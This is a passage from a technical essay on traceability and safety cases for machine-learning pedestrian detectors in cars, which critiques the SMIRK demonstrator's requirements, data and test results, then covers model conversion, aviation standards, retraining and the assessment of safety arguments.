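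The team first gave the autoencoder whole images, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. They then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of the box to standard proportions worked best. Even then, the autoencoder couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They learned that choosing which pixels to give the autoencoder is an important design decision, and they regard that choice as an open question.

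This monitor can only prevent braking, so whenever it wrongly rejects a person, SMIRK misses a pedestrian whom the detector had found.

### From "if and only if" to measurable limits

The trace starts at SYS-SAF-REQ1, which requires SMIRK to start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard analysis found one hazard for each half of that condition. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. SMIRK might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian (*ghost braking*), which can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats ghost braking as the main hazard, which explains why SMIRK has a monitor that only prevents braking.

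The team derived one ML safety requirement from each half:

- **SYS-ML-REQ1:** the component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is less than four seconds.
- **SYS-ML-REQ2:** the component shall reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

The two requirements conflict when a real pedestrian does not resemble the training data, and the safety case has no rule for which one takes priority.

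The four-second threshold is documented as coming from PeVi, an earlier system whose architecture SMIRK follows. PeVi only warns the driver, but SMIRK brakes with full force. At 70 km/h, a car is 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian when the time to collision falls to four seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², it stops after 24 metres, 54 metres short of the pedestrian. Such an early emergency stop hardly fits the words "only if". The team checked the threshold against braking distances, but that check can only show that SMIRK brakes early enough, not whether it brakes too early.

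Six performance requirements and four robustness requirements sit below the two ML safety requirements. The team adapted most of them from Gauerhof and colleagues and took the 93% in SYS-PER-REQ1 from an example in the AMLAS guidance. An assessor can trace these numbers to their sources but can't derive them from an acceptable crash rate. The team also clarified Gauerhof and colleagues' ambiguous limit of one miss in five frames by stating in SYS-PER-REQ4 that it applies to sequences of five consecutive images.

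The four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres, and none has a numerical limit of its own. For example, SYS-ROB-REQ4 requires the component to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

### Twenty data requirements and eight figures

The team wrote 20 data requirements, grouped by whether they make the data relevant, complete, balanced or accurate. A matrix links them to the 12 requirements on the component. A mark means that a data requirement contributes at least partly to meeting a component requirement, but the matrix doesn't record how or why.

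The matrix also has only 19 columns for the 20 data requirements. It omits DAT-BAL-REQ3, which requires examples both with and without pedestrians and therefore bears directly on ghost braking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* explains that the team included this requirement partly to answer questions that assessors might ask, but an assessor who relied on the matrix wouldn't find it. The matrix also marks SYS-PER-REQ4 as unrelated to the data, although testing a limit on sequences requires data that contains sequences.

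The simulator offers eight human figures. For each, the team scripted 616 scenarios in which the figure crosses the road or moves along it. They assigned each figure to only one dataset.

| Dataset | Human figures | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
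| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split prevents the detector from scoring well just because it was trained on the test figures, but it also leaves no children or construction workers in the training data. DAT-COM-REQ2 requires images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, and the three datasets meet this requirement only when combined.

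The check on age balance has the same weakness. Children make up 12.5% of the whole collection, close to the 12% of pedestrians killed in Sweden who are under 20, but the development data contains no children. The team should have written separate requirements for the training data and the verification data, because the two serve different purposes.

DAT-COM-REQ3 requires the data to include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The slowest pedestrian in the scripts walks at 1 m/s, so none stands still. The team cites the variety of bounding-box shapes as evidence that the data meets the requirement, because it indicates that the pedestrians walk and run. This evidence could not have revealed that standing pedestrians were missing, but the list of scripted speeds shows it. The gap may be harmless, since the detector looks at single images and a standing person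 can look much like a walking one.

A simulator's one clear advantage is its labels. It tracks which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so SMIRK avoids the missing boxes that Penquitt and colleagues found in KITTI. Automatic labels can still mislead. In one example, a pedestrian is only partly in view, and the correct box is much larger than the part a person would notice, probably because of a single visible pixel below the arm.

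Images without pedestrians were harder to specify, and the team doesn't know how to write good data requirements for them. Only 1.98% of the development images have no pedestrian, and 0.23% show a cylinder. The team found that the cylinders were essential for teaching the detector to distinguish simple shapes from people. They list among their main lessons that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so a simulator provides far less variety than a real road.

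The specification of the operational design domain makes this worse. It allows no objects except a single pedestrian, but DAT-REL-REQ7 requires the shapes to be of types that may appear in that domain. Taken literally, the specification rules out the cones and cubes that could cause ghost braking.

### The independent test

Engineers from Infotiv, who had not helped develop the model, tested it on 208,884 verification images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. They measured the results with and without the autoencoder.

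| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-PER-REQ1: pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| SYS-PER-REQ2: pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% (165 images) | 3.2% (2,927 images) |
| SYS-PER-REQ3: false positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| SYS-PER-REQ4: sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

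The team concluded that SMIRK met all the requirements.

The detector alone produced twice as many false positives as SYS-PER-REQ3 allows. The team had set the detector's confidence threshold to give 0.1% false positives on validation images, in which the only shape was the cylinder, and the threshold worked less well for new shapes. The autoencoder then rejected all the shapes, which is the best argument for the monitor.

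Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false positives but also rejected real pedestrians, adding 2,762 misses, or nine for each false positive removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres.

### One construction worker

The results for separate slices of the data show who these pedestrians were.

| Slice of the verification data | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor | Added misses |
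|---|---|---|---|
| Male (the construction worker) | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Female (the woman in business clothes) | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. He was not in the autoencoder's training data, so it rejected him as unfamiliar, as SYS-ML-REQ2 requires. The internal test, which used two pedestrian figures, did not reveal this problem, since the monitor added only 20 misses within 50 metres.

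If the three figures appear equally often within 50 metres, each is in about 29,000 images. With the monitor, SMIRK therefore missed the construction worker in almost 9% of his images at that distance, more than the 7% limit. The overall rate is 3.2% because the other two figures lower the average. SYS-PER-REQ2 sets a limit for all pedestrians together, so the team could correctly report that SMIRK met it. But SYS-ROB-REQ4 requires the component to identify people "irrespective of their appearance", and a component that misses one type of pedestrian about ten times as often as another at close range does not do that.

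The team did make a separate calculation for children, who had the most misses in total. Nearly all of those misses were beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements, and the miss rate within 50 metres was 0.81%. The team called this the most troublesome slice. They did not repeat the calculation for the construction worker, and he isn't mentioned in their log of erroneous behaviour, which lists partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's poor results at close range.

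SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so if the monitor rejects a pedestrian once, the car won't brake for them at all. In operation, a single rejection could therefore do more harm than the miss rate suggests. Above 45 km/h, the first check for a stationary pedestrian happens more than 50 metres away, where the monitor added no misses. At lower speeds, or if someone steps out late, the first check happens at the distances where the monitor rejected the construction worker.

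The large number of test images doesn't make these results more general. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 scripted scenarios, about 110 images from each, so even a rule-of-three bound would have to use the number of scenarios, not images. Only three pedestrian figures represent differences in appearance. One of them turned out to be a problem, and nobody can estimate from this how many other kinds of clothing would cause problems.

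### A limit of 1% or 3%

SYS-PER-REQ4 requires that the component miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of five-image sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The test results use a limit of 3% for the same requirement. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences contain two or more misses, so SMIRK passes the test but fails the requirement as written.

The preprint and the published journal version of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* both contain the two limits, with no explanation of the difference. The team may have relaxed the limit and forgotten to update the requirement, or someone may have made a typo. The identifier SYS-PER-REQ4 is the same in both places, so software that checks only whether the link exists would not detect the mismatch.

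The detector alone easily meets the stricter limit, at 0.13%. With the monitor added, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more misses if the misses were spread randomly over all the images. The actual figure is six times as high because the misses cluster, which SYS-PER-REQ4 is meant to limit.

### What the percentages count

The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what their metrics meant, and they recommend internal training for other projects. For example, a box that overlaps the pedestrian too little counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. They therefore use "ghost braking" only for the car's behavior and "false positive" only for the model's output. They selected models by a single metric, average precision at an overlap of 0.5, because a more complex one would have been harder to interpret. They warn that this choice builds trade-offs into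 the model, so the whole team has to agree on it.

Some of the published percentages are still hard to compare. The 94.4% for SYS-PER-REQ1 is the number of identified pedestrians divided by all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 that show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score 96.3%. For children, the team divided by the images with a child in them and got 99.4%. The same calculation for all pedestrians would give 98.0%.

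Their explanation of the remaining false positives doesn't match the counts either. They attribute most of them to distant children whose boxes overlapped too little. That is true of the whole dataset, but only 5 of the 23 false positives within 80 metres involve a child.

SYS-PER-REQ5 requires the component to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. The largest error was 12.8 centimetres, but this figure presumably covers only the sideways position, with the distance coming from elsewhere. At 80 metres, an adult is only about 20 pixels tall in SMIRK's camera image, so a one-pixel error in the height of the bounding box would change a distance estimate by about 4 metres. An assessor would need to know what the 12.8-centimetre figure covers before relying on it.

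The slice for occluded pedestrians is also narrower than its name suggests. It consists of 1,031 images in which the edge of the picture cuts off part of the person, because the scenes contain no objects that could hide a pedestrian. With the monitor, SMIRK missed 22% of these people. The slice refers to the data requirement on viewing angles, not the one on partial views, so an assessor who started from the partial-view requirement wouldn't find this result.

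### Twenty-five encounters in the simulator

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios as soon as the time to collision fell to four seconds, and it never braked for a shape. The detector took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, well within the 100 milliseconds that 10 frames per second allow.

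The car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one scenario, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11.00 to 3.11 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s.

Both scenarios count as passes because the criterion is that SMIRK starts to brake. This is reasonable for the first. For the second, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* states that SMIRK brakes but barely reduces the speed, and does not explain why. The car in the first scenario must have braked at an average of at least 3.7 m/s² to lose that much speed in 15 metres. With the same braking, the second car would have hit the pedestrian at about 12 m/s, and with hard braking at 8 m/s², at between 3 and 4 m/s. Something may have gone wrong in the braking, the simulation or the recording.

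According to the rationale for SYS-SAF-REQ1, SMIRK should reduce the force of an impact it can't prevent. The team didn't put this into the requirement itself, so no test had to check it.

In 19 of the 25 scenarios, the car stayed at least 16 metres from the pedestrian, which adds to the suspicion that the four-second threshold triggers full braking too early. No test has a criterion for braking too early when a pedestrian is ahead, so the "only if" half of the requirement is tested only with shapes.

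The choice of scenarios has gaps too. The team identified 2,430 combinations of conditions and used a tool to choose 25 that were supposed to include every pair of conditions. But six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of these, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. The published list covers 21 of the 30. The construction worker, for example, never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it.

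The results also don't always match the planned tests. In about half of the scenarios, the car's initial speed is outside the planned range. One plan specifies a fast car (15 to 20 m/s), but the recorded initial speed is 3.73 m/s. An assessor can match a plan to its result by number and still not know which test the team ran.

The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. This is weak evidence that he is safe, because if the monitor rejected him in 9% of encounters, all four tests would still pass about 69% of the time.

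The simulated radar is another weakness. The team gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes a simple spherical one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

Three members of the team decided that SMIRK had passed the system tests of its two ML safety requirements. They work for RISE and Semcon, which developed the detector, so this decision, unlike the image test, wasn't independent.

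### What each endpoint contributed

An assessor who follows the links to the data finds no construction worker among the training figures, which is a likely cause of SMIRK's worst result. But the assessor could not have predicted that result from the links, because the team trained both networks on the same three figures, and the detector performed well on the construction worker while the autoencoder did not.

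SMIRK's trace stops at a weight file of about 14 megabytes, with no endpoint inside the networks, and the team acknowledges that the models' outputs come without explanations. Explaining the detector's outputs would have helped little, since the added misses came from the monitor. Comparing the autoencoder's reconstructions of the construction worker with the original images might have been more useful, because it could have shown which parts of him the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

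The Swedish group had favoured the monitor as the endpoint for traces since 2018, but the monitor's own trace ends in another neural network. The monitor reduced false positives to about a seventh of the limit, but it caused 94% of the missed pedestrians within 50 metres.

Only the test results showed how often the monitor rejected the construction worker, and that was partly luck. The team had divided the pedestrians by sex and age out of concern for fairness, and he happened to be the only man in the verification data. If there had been several men, their average could have hidden his rejection rate, just as the overall average did.

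The team had checked its documents more carefully than many projects do. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the system requirements and the data specification, first individually and then together, and the project's version history records every resulting change. Software could have found some of the remaining faults, such as the missing column in the matrix and the two limits for SYS-PER-REQ4. To find the others, somebody had to recalculate a result for one figure, compare a threshold with its original purpose, or ask why a braking car had not slowed down. All of these faults occurred even though the trace links existed and led to the right documents.

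The trace is missing one link because the companies were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. This is understandable for a research demonstrator, but an assessor of a real car would need that information to check whether the testers were independent.

To fix the missed detection of the construction worker, the team could add him to the training data and retrain both networks. It would then need a new pedestrian figure for the independent test, but it has already used all eight in the simulator's catalogue.

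## Keeping the trace valid in deployed software and after updates

SMIRK runs on an ordinary computer alongside its simulator. A production car has a chip with less memory and power, so engineers usually convert the trained model before they install it. Test results from the ordinary computer count as evidence about the car only if the converted model behaves the same way.

The trace therefore needs a second part, from the trained model to the inference software. This part is much easier than the first, because the trained model defines exactly what the inference software has to compute for every image. Engineers can turn that into a requirement, write code for it, and review and test the code as they do for the brake function. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and for classic systematic faults, such as programming errors.

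Success here shows only that the copy is faithful. Perfect inference software would have reproduced SMIRK's rejection of the construction worker exactly.

### What can change between the workstation and the car

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the differences between the development and target environments, evaluate how these could affect the safety requirements, and define countermeasures if necessary. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an aviation report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes such differences in detail.

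One difference is number precision. Workstations usually store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, but many car chips work faster with 8-bit integers. *Quantisation* replaces a weight x with the integer

Q(x) = round(x / s), where s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Here n is the number of bits, and α and β are the ends of the range that the integers have to cover. This is the simplest version, for a range centred on zero. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, s is about 0.0039. A weight of 0.0173 becomes the integer 4, which stands for 0.0157 and is 9% too small. Hundreds of millions of such errors may cancel out or add up.

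Engineers may also *prune* the network by removing weights that seem to matter little, and then train it further. Cima and colleagues recommend doing any quantisation or pruning that needs extra training before verifying the model, so that the tests apply to the modified network.

The compiler can change results too. Suppose a chip that rounds to three significant digits multiplies 1.23 by 1.45 and then subtracts 1.78. With separate instructions, it rounds the product to 1.78, and the subtraction leaves 0. With a single *fused* instruction, it rounds only once, at the end, and gets 0.0035. A reviewer can't see the difference in the source code, because the compiler chooses the instruction.

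Other code prepares the image before it reaches the network. In Hawkins's road-sign example, this code may adjust the light level, remove noise and resize the image. If the training program shrinks images by averaging neighbouring pixels and the car's code does it by keeping every second pixel, a distant pedestrian's legs may look different to the network. A comparison between workstation and car should therefore start from the raw camera image.

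Timing matters even when every output is correct. The car in the earlier calculation had 1.9 seconds to spare, or about 19 attempts to detect the pedestrian at 10 frames per second. If the chip processes only 5 frames per second, the car gets 9 attempts. Recall per image stays the same, so a test on single images would not reveal the problem.

Finally, hardware faults can change the network's weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the 32-bit weight 0.0173 turns it into about 6 × 10³⁶, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by about one part in ten million. A checksum at start-up detects damage to the stored weights, but detecting a bit that flips during the drive requires error-correcting memory or repeated checks.

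Engineers also have to justify their trust in the tools that train, convert and compile the model. Inspecting these tools is hardly practical, because the training framework TensorFlow alone contained more than 9,500 C++ source files in 2021. Cima and colleagues explain that the aviation standard DO-178C requires qualification of a tool only when it replaces or automates part of the process and nobody verifies its output. A team can therefore test the converted model on the target chip instead of qualifying the converter.

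They warn that hardware built for operation may be too slow to process large datasets. This seems manageable for a pedestrian detector, since SMIRK's 208,884 verification images would take under six hours at 10 frames per second.

### An equivalence test with a tolerance

Cima and colleagues distinguish several grades of equivalence between two versions of a network. The outputs may be identical for every input, within a fixed distance of each other for every input, or in agreement only on average. Agreement on average is too weak for detecting pedestrians, because two detectors can each find 960 of the same 1,000 people but miss different ones.

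Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to derive the fixed distance from a requirement. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, and one of their networks estimates an aircraft's mass. Their method has two steps:

1. Test the original model against the true values. The gap between its result and the requirement is the budget for conversion errors.
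2. Calculate how far the outputs may move without exceeding the budget. Then run both versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

The second step needs no labels because the original model's outputs serve as the reference. In the example, the model must explain at least 83% of the variation in the true mass, and it explains 84.1%. Valot and colleagues calculated a tolerance of 0.008 on the model's output scale and compared several versions on 4,288 inputs.

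| Version | Largest deviation | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point cut to 16 bits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

The tolerance looks too generous. If no output moves by more than ε, the guaranteed limit is

new mean squared error ≤ old mean squared error + 2ε · (mean absolute error) + ε²

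because conversion could push every estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Valot and colleagues' formula uses the model's bias (0.017) in place of its mean absolute error (0.053). With the larger figure, the tolerance falls to about 0.003, and the 16-bit floating-point version becomes a borderline case. Conversion errors are unlikely to line up so badly, but a tolerance that is meant as a guarantee has to allow for it.

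The same method works for a pedestrian detector. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector accepts boxes with a score of at least 0.50 and must find 93% of pedestrians. The trained model finds 9,600 of 10,000. Conversion could cause the detector to miss any of these 9,600 whose score is only just above 0.50.

| Largest permitted change in score | Pedestrians who could be lost | Worst-case recall |
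|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 95.5% |
| 0.03 | 150 | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 280 | 93.2% |
| 0.07 | 420 | 91.8% |

The team can set the tolerance at 0.05. The 8-bit version passes if no score changes by more than 0.04. The team has to repeat the calculation for false alarms, using boxes that score just below 0.50. It also has to repeat the calculation for each slice of the data, because low scores probably cluster among distant or partly hidden people.

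Box positions also need a tolerance, and distant pedestrians determine how large it can be. A pedestrian 50 metres away may fill a box of only 10 by 24 pixels. If every edge of a perfect box that size moves inwards by one pixel, the intersection over union falls to 0.73. For a box ten times as large in each direction, it falls only to 0.97.

This kind of test covers only the inputs the team tries. By the rule of three, 4,288 inputs without an excessive deviation show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.07% of similar inputs would produce one. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may not be enough for this purpose. A car maker could establish a much lower limit at little cost by using millions of unlabelled images from its fleet.

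A later study from the same group, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), required identical outputs and tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. Eight matched the trained model exactly on the test set. The ninth differed because its compiler had used fused instructions, and a stricter compiler setting fixed this. Four of the eight use 16-bit integers, so the team presumably compared them with a reference in the same format, and the conversion to that format needs separate evidence.

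Requiring exact equality means the team does not have to agree on a tolerance. This is realistic for a small network on a simple processor, but harder for a large detector on a chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel, because the order of the additions affects the rounding.

### Where aviation resumes the conventional trace

The helicopter team followed ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard being written jointly by the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE. The process is W-shaped. In the first half, developers go from requirements through data to a trained model, which they verify. They then write an *ML model description*, which records the network's operations and weights independently of the training program. In the second half, programmers implement that description under DO-178C, with the usual requirements, code and tests.

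The description is thus a design document, and conventional tracing resumes from it. It does not close the gap between functional needs and the trained design. In its slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the SAE International and EUROCAE committee states that the design produced by training is not directly traceable to functional needs. Evidence about the data and the learning process has to cover that gap.

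Valot, Mechouche and colleagues found it unclear how the requirements on the model relate to the high-level software requirements in DO-178C, so they treated the two as the same. One software requirement is therefore that the average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. They measured 1.9% with the trained model and claim the same result for the flight computer because its outputs match the model's exactly.

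Implementation can also require changes to the model. The helicopter network used functions that were slow to compute or had no upper limit, which could cause numerical overflow. The team replaced them with simple functions that limit values to between 0 and 1. The result is a different network that may need further training, so the earlier test results no longer apply.

The standard is still a draft. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stay frozen in operation, up to design assurance level C, the middle of five levels. There is no official conversion to ASILs, but the limit at level C excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous, so an equivalent rule for cars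 would probably not cover a pedestrian detector at ASIL D.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA (2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a third issue of its guidance, which was proposed in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second rule proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

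ISO/PAS 8800 already allows car makers to write a model description and trace their inference software to it.

### What the trace has to record

A link from a requirement to "the pedestrian detector" becomes ambiguous once the detector has two versions, so each link has to identify the exact version of each item it connects.

| Item | Why its version matters |
|---|---|
| Requirement and its limit | SMIRK had limits of 1% and 3% under one identifier |
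| Images, labels and their division into datasets | Corrected labels change both the training and the test score |
| Training code, settings, libraries and random seed | Engineers need them to investigate or repeat the training |
| Starting weights | They carry over what an earlier network learned from other data |
| Trained weights, with a checksum | They determine the detector's behaviour |
| Thresholds of the detector and monitor | A higher detection threshold loses pedestrians without changing a weight |
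| Preprocessing code, converter, compiler and its settings | A single compiler setting can change the output |
| Test set, results and earlier uses of the set | A set that developers have used no longer gives independent evidence |

Teams easily forget to record where the starting weights came from. Hawkins's sign detector starts from a network used in an autonomous truck, so part of its training history is in another project. Hawkins recommends keeping a log of each development decision and its reason, which is the natural place to record the origin of the weights.

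Reusing the random seed does not guarantee that a second training run will produce the same network. Cima and colleagues note that parallel hardware can make floating-point results vary between runs. The team therefore has to archive the weights as well as the training procedure.

### Evidence that lapses after retraining

Suppose the detector misses people in dark coats, and the team trains it further on images of them. One training step on image i changes the loss on another image j by approximately

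change in Lⱼ ≈ −η · gⱼᵀgᵢ

where gᵢ and gⱼ are again the slopes of the loss on the two images and η is the step size. If the slopes point in similar directions, the step also helps with image j. If they point in opposing directions, it does harm. For a network with only two weights, slopes of (3, 1) and (−2, 1) give a product of −5, so a step of size 0.01 raises the loss on image j by about 0.05. Fixing one fault can therefore easily create another.

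When an engineer changes the two-second limit in the brake function, the traces show which tests to repeat. Retraining changes the whole weight file, so it affects every requirement linked to that file.

Evidence about the code can remain valid after the model is retrained. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues keep the weights in a separate file with its own checksum, so they can retrain the model without changing the software. Their code has to work for any weights within set limits, and they check each new file against those limits. They expect retrained weights to stay within them because training usually doesn't move weights far from their starting values. This isn't guaranteed, but the check would detect any weights outside the limits.

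What the team has to renew therefore depends on the change.

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New chip or compiler, same weights | Data and model test results, if the equivalence test passes | Equivalence, timing and hardware analysis |
| New detection threshold | Data and code evidence | Misses and false alarms, recalculated from stored scores; vehicle tests |
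| Retrained weights, same architecture | Code reviews and unit tests | Model, slice, monitor, equivalence and vehicle tests |
| New operating area | Code evidence | Everything from the hazard analysis down that the new area affects |

Testers comparing an old and a new detector should check which pedestrians each one misses, as well as how many. Suppose the old version misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 180. The new version might have found 60 people the old one missed, and missed 40 the old one found. If 30 of those 40 are children at night, the team should reject the update. The overall improvement may also be due to chance. If each of the 100 changed results were equally likely to go either way, a difference of 20 or more in either direction would arise about 6% of the time.

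Passing this comparison doesn't replace the original test for the updated network, because the earlier results were evidence about a different network. If the requirement allows one failure in 10,000 encounters and the test requires 30,000 encounters without a failure, repeating it on a track for every monthly update would take 360,000 staged encounters a year.

Repeated use also weakens a test set. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass would be 64%. The real figure would be lower because tests on the same data are not independent. The team still needs fresh verification data from time to time and a record of every attempt.

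### From an incident back to a requirement

Deployed cars provide new evidence. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers find wrong predictions in operation, send the images for relabelling, retrain the model and deploy it again. This improves the model efficiently but can bypass the requirements, because developers may go straight from an incident to new images without asking whether the existing requirement covered the situation.

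The loop also depends on noticing the error. A car can't report a pedestrian it never detected, so the manufacturer has to look for indirect signs, such as disagreements between camera and lidar, sudden braking or complaints from other people.

Outside complaints were important in a 2025 case involving Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States. In September, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from there. It updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had counted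 19 violations since August, reported more after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January 2026.

An engineer could trace the Atlanta incident back to three different requirements. The car may have failed to detect the signals, which would point to a perception requirement. It may have stopped and then moved off too early, which would satisfy a requirement to stop for school buses but not one to wait until the signals end. Or the requirements may not have covered a bus whose signals are out of view, when the car should perhaps assume that children are crossing. More training images might solve the first problem but would do little for the other two.

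The 19 violations in Austin over about 13 weeks average roughly 1.5 a week. If the amount of driving near school buses stayed the same after a correction, it would take two weeks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and far longer to show that it was acceptably low. A manufacturer can complete a software recall by installing the update on every car, but it can close the trace from the incident only when tests show that the new version meets the corrected requirement.

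## What the safety case must show, and who judges it

A trace leads an assessor to the evidence, and the safety case has to explain why that evidence is enough. For the driverless car in town, it must support the claim that the car, with this network installed, stops for pedestrians reliably enough. That claim depends on six premises.

| Premise | Supporting evidence | Strongest doubt | What would answer the doubt |
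|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The allocated requirement is right | Hazard analysis; a list of scenarios, each with a requirement | A scenario that nobody listed, such as crossing away from a crosswalk | Outsiders compare the list with crash records and recordings from the intended roads |
| 2. Meeting the ML safety requirement is enough to meet the allocated one | A derivation that the assessor can recalculate | A model could pass and still hit people, for example because its misses come in long runs | The team searches for such a model on paper and adds limits on whole encounters |
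| 3. The data fits the ODD | Data requirements, coverage figures and label checks | Some people or conditions are missing from both the training and the test data | The team compares the data with a random sample of recordings from the intended roads |
| 4. The measured performance holds with stated confidence | An independent test with an upper bound for each slice | Many encounters are near-copies, or developers have already used the test data | Testers count people instead of frames and log every use of the test set |
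| 5. The remaining failures are known, and something else handles them | A failure log with a countermeasure for each entry | Some failures have never occurred in a test, or the countermeasure fails for the same reason as the network | Testers put an upper bound on all failures together; engineers analyse shared causes |
| 6. The car runs the model that was tested | Checksums and an equivalence test | The car prepares images differently or processes fewer of them | Testers start from raw camera images on the car's own chip |

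A trace with a single endpoint supports only some of these premises. Links to images bear on the third premise, and links to test results bear on the fourth, but an assessor who follows both still doesn't know whether the car runs the weights that were tested.

The fifth premise can't be true as written, because nobody can list every remaining failure of a network. SMIRK's error log, for example, left out the construction worker. The team should split the premise into one claim that it has a countermeasure for each failure it has seen, and another that all other failures together are rarer than a stated rate. The first claim often adds requirements at the top of the table. If the countermeasure for misses in dense fog is to keep the car out of dense fog, some component needs its own allocated requirement to recognise dense fog. The second claim needs tests on randomly sampled encounters.

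A team can largely avoid relying on the second premise by testing the whole car against the requirement to stop. If the car passes 30,000 independent encounters, it matters much less whether the team derived its limit on recall correctly. Few teams could run that many tests for every new version, so most will need the derivation.

Because all six premises have to be true, the doubts accumulate. An assessor who is 95% confident in each premise may be only 70% confident in all six together, or 74% if the doubts are independent. Let x be the probability that at least one premise is false. Let p be the probability of failure per encounter if all the premises are true, and q the probability if one is false. The overall probability is then

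(1 − x)·p + x·q

Suppose the tests support a p of 10⁻⁴, x is only 5%, and the car would fail once in 100 encounters if a premise were false. The overall chance of failure per encounter is then about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the intended limit. Even if p were zero, it would be 5 × 10⁻⁴. More tests of the same kind would help little, so the team should work on its weakest premise instead.

### Goal structuring notation and the AMLAS patterns

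Safety engineers often draw an argument like this in *goal structuring notation* (GSN). A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how the goals below it support the one above. A circle, called a solution, refers to evidence such as a test report. Context, assumptions and justifications go at the side, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

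For the pedestrian detector, the top goal might be that the detector meets its allocated requirement in the ODD, with the ODD description attached as context. One strategy could be to argue separately about each slice of pedestrians, giving each slice its own goal that ends in a circle with that slice's test result. The argument also needs a goal stating that the slices together include all pedestrians, which is easy to forget because no test report corresponds to it.

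The AMLAS guidance contains a GSN template, called an *argument pattern*, for each of its six stages. The team fills in each template with its own system, requirements and evidence, as SMIRK's developers did.

| AMLAS pattern | Main claim | Premise above |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | Assumes the first |
| Requirements | The ML safety requirements are a valid refinement of the allocated ones | Second |
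| Data | The data is sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Third |
| Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it meets the requirements on internal test data | Supports the fourth |
| Verification | The model meets the ML safety requirements on independent data | Fourth |
| Deployment | The allocated requirements still hold once the component is in the system, including when it makes errors | Fifth and sixth |

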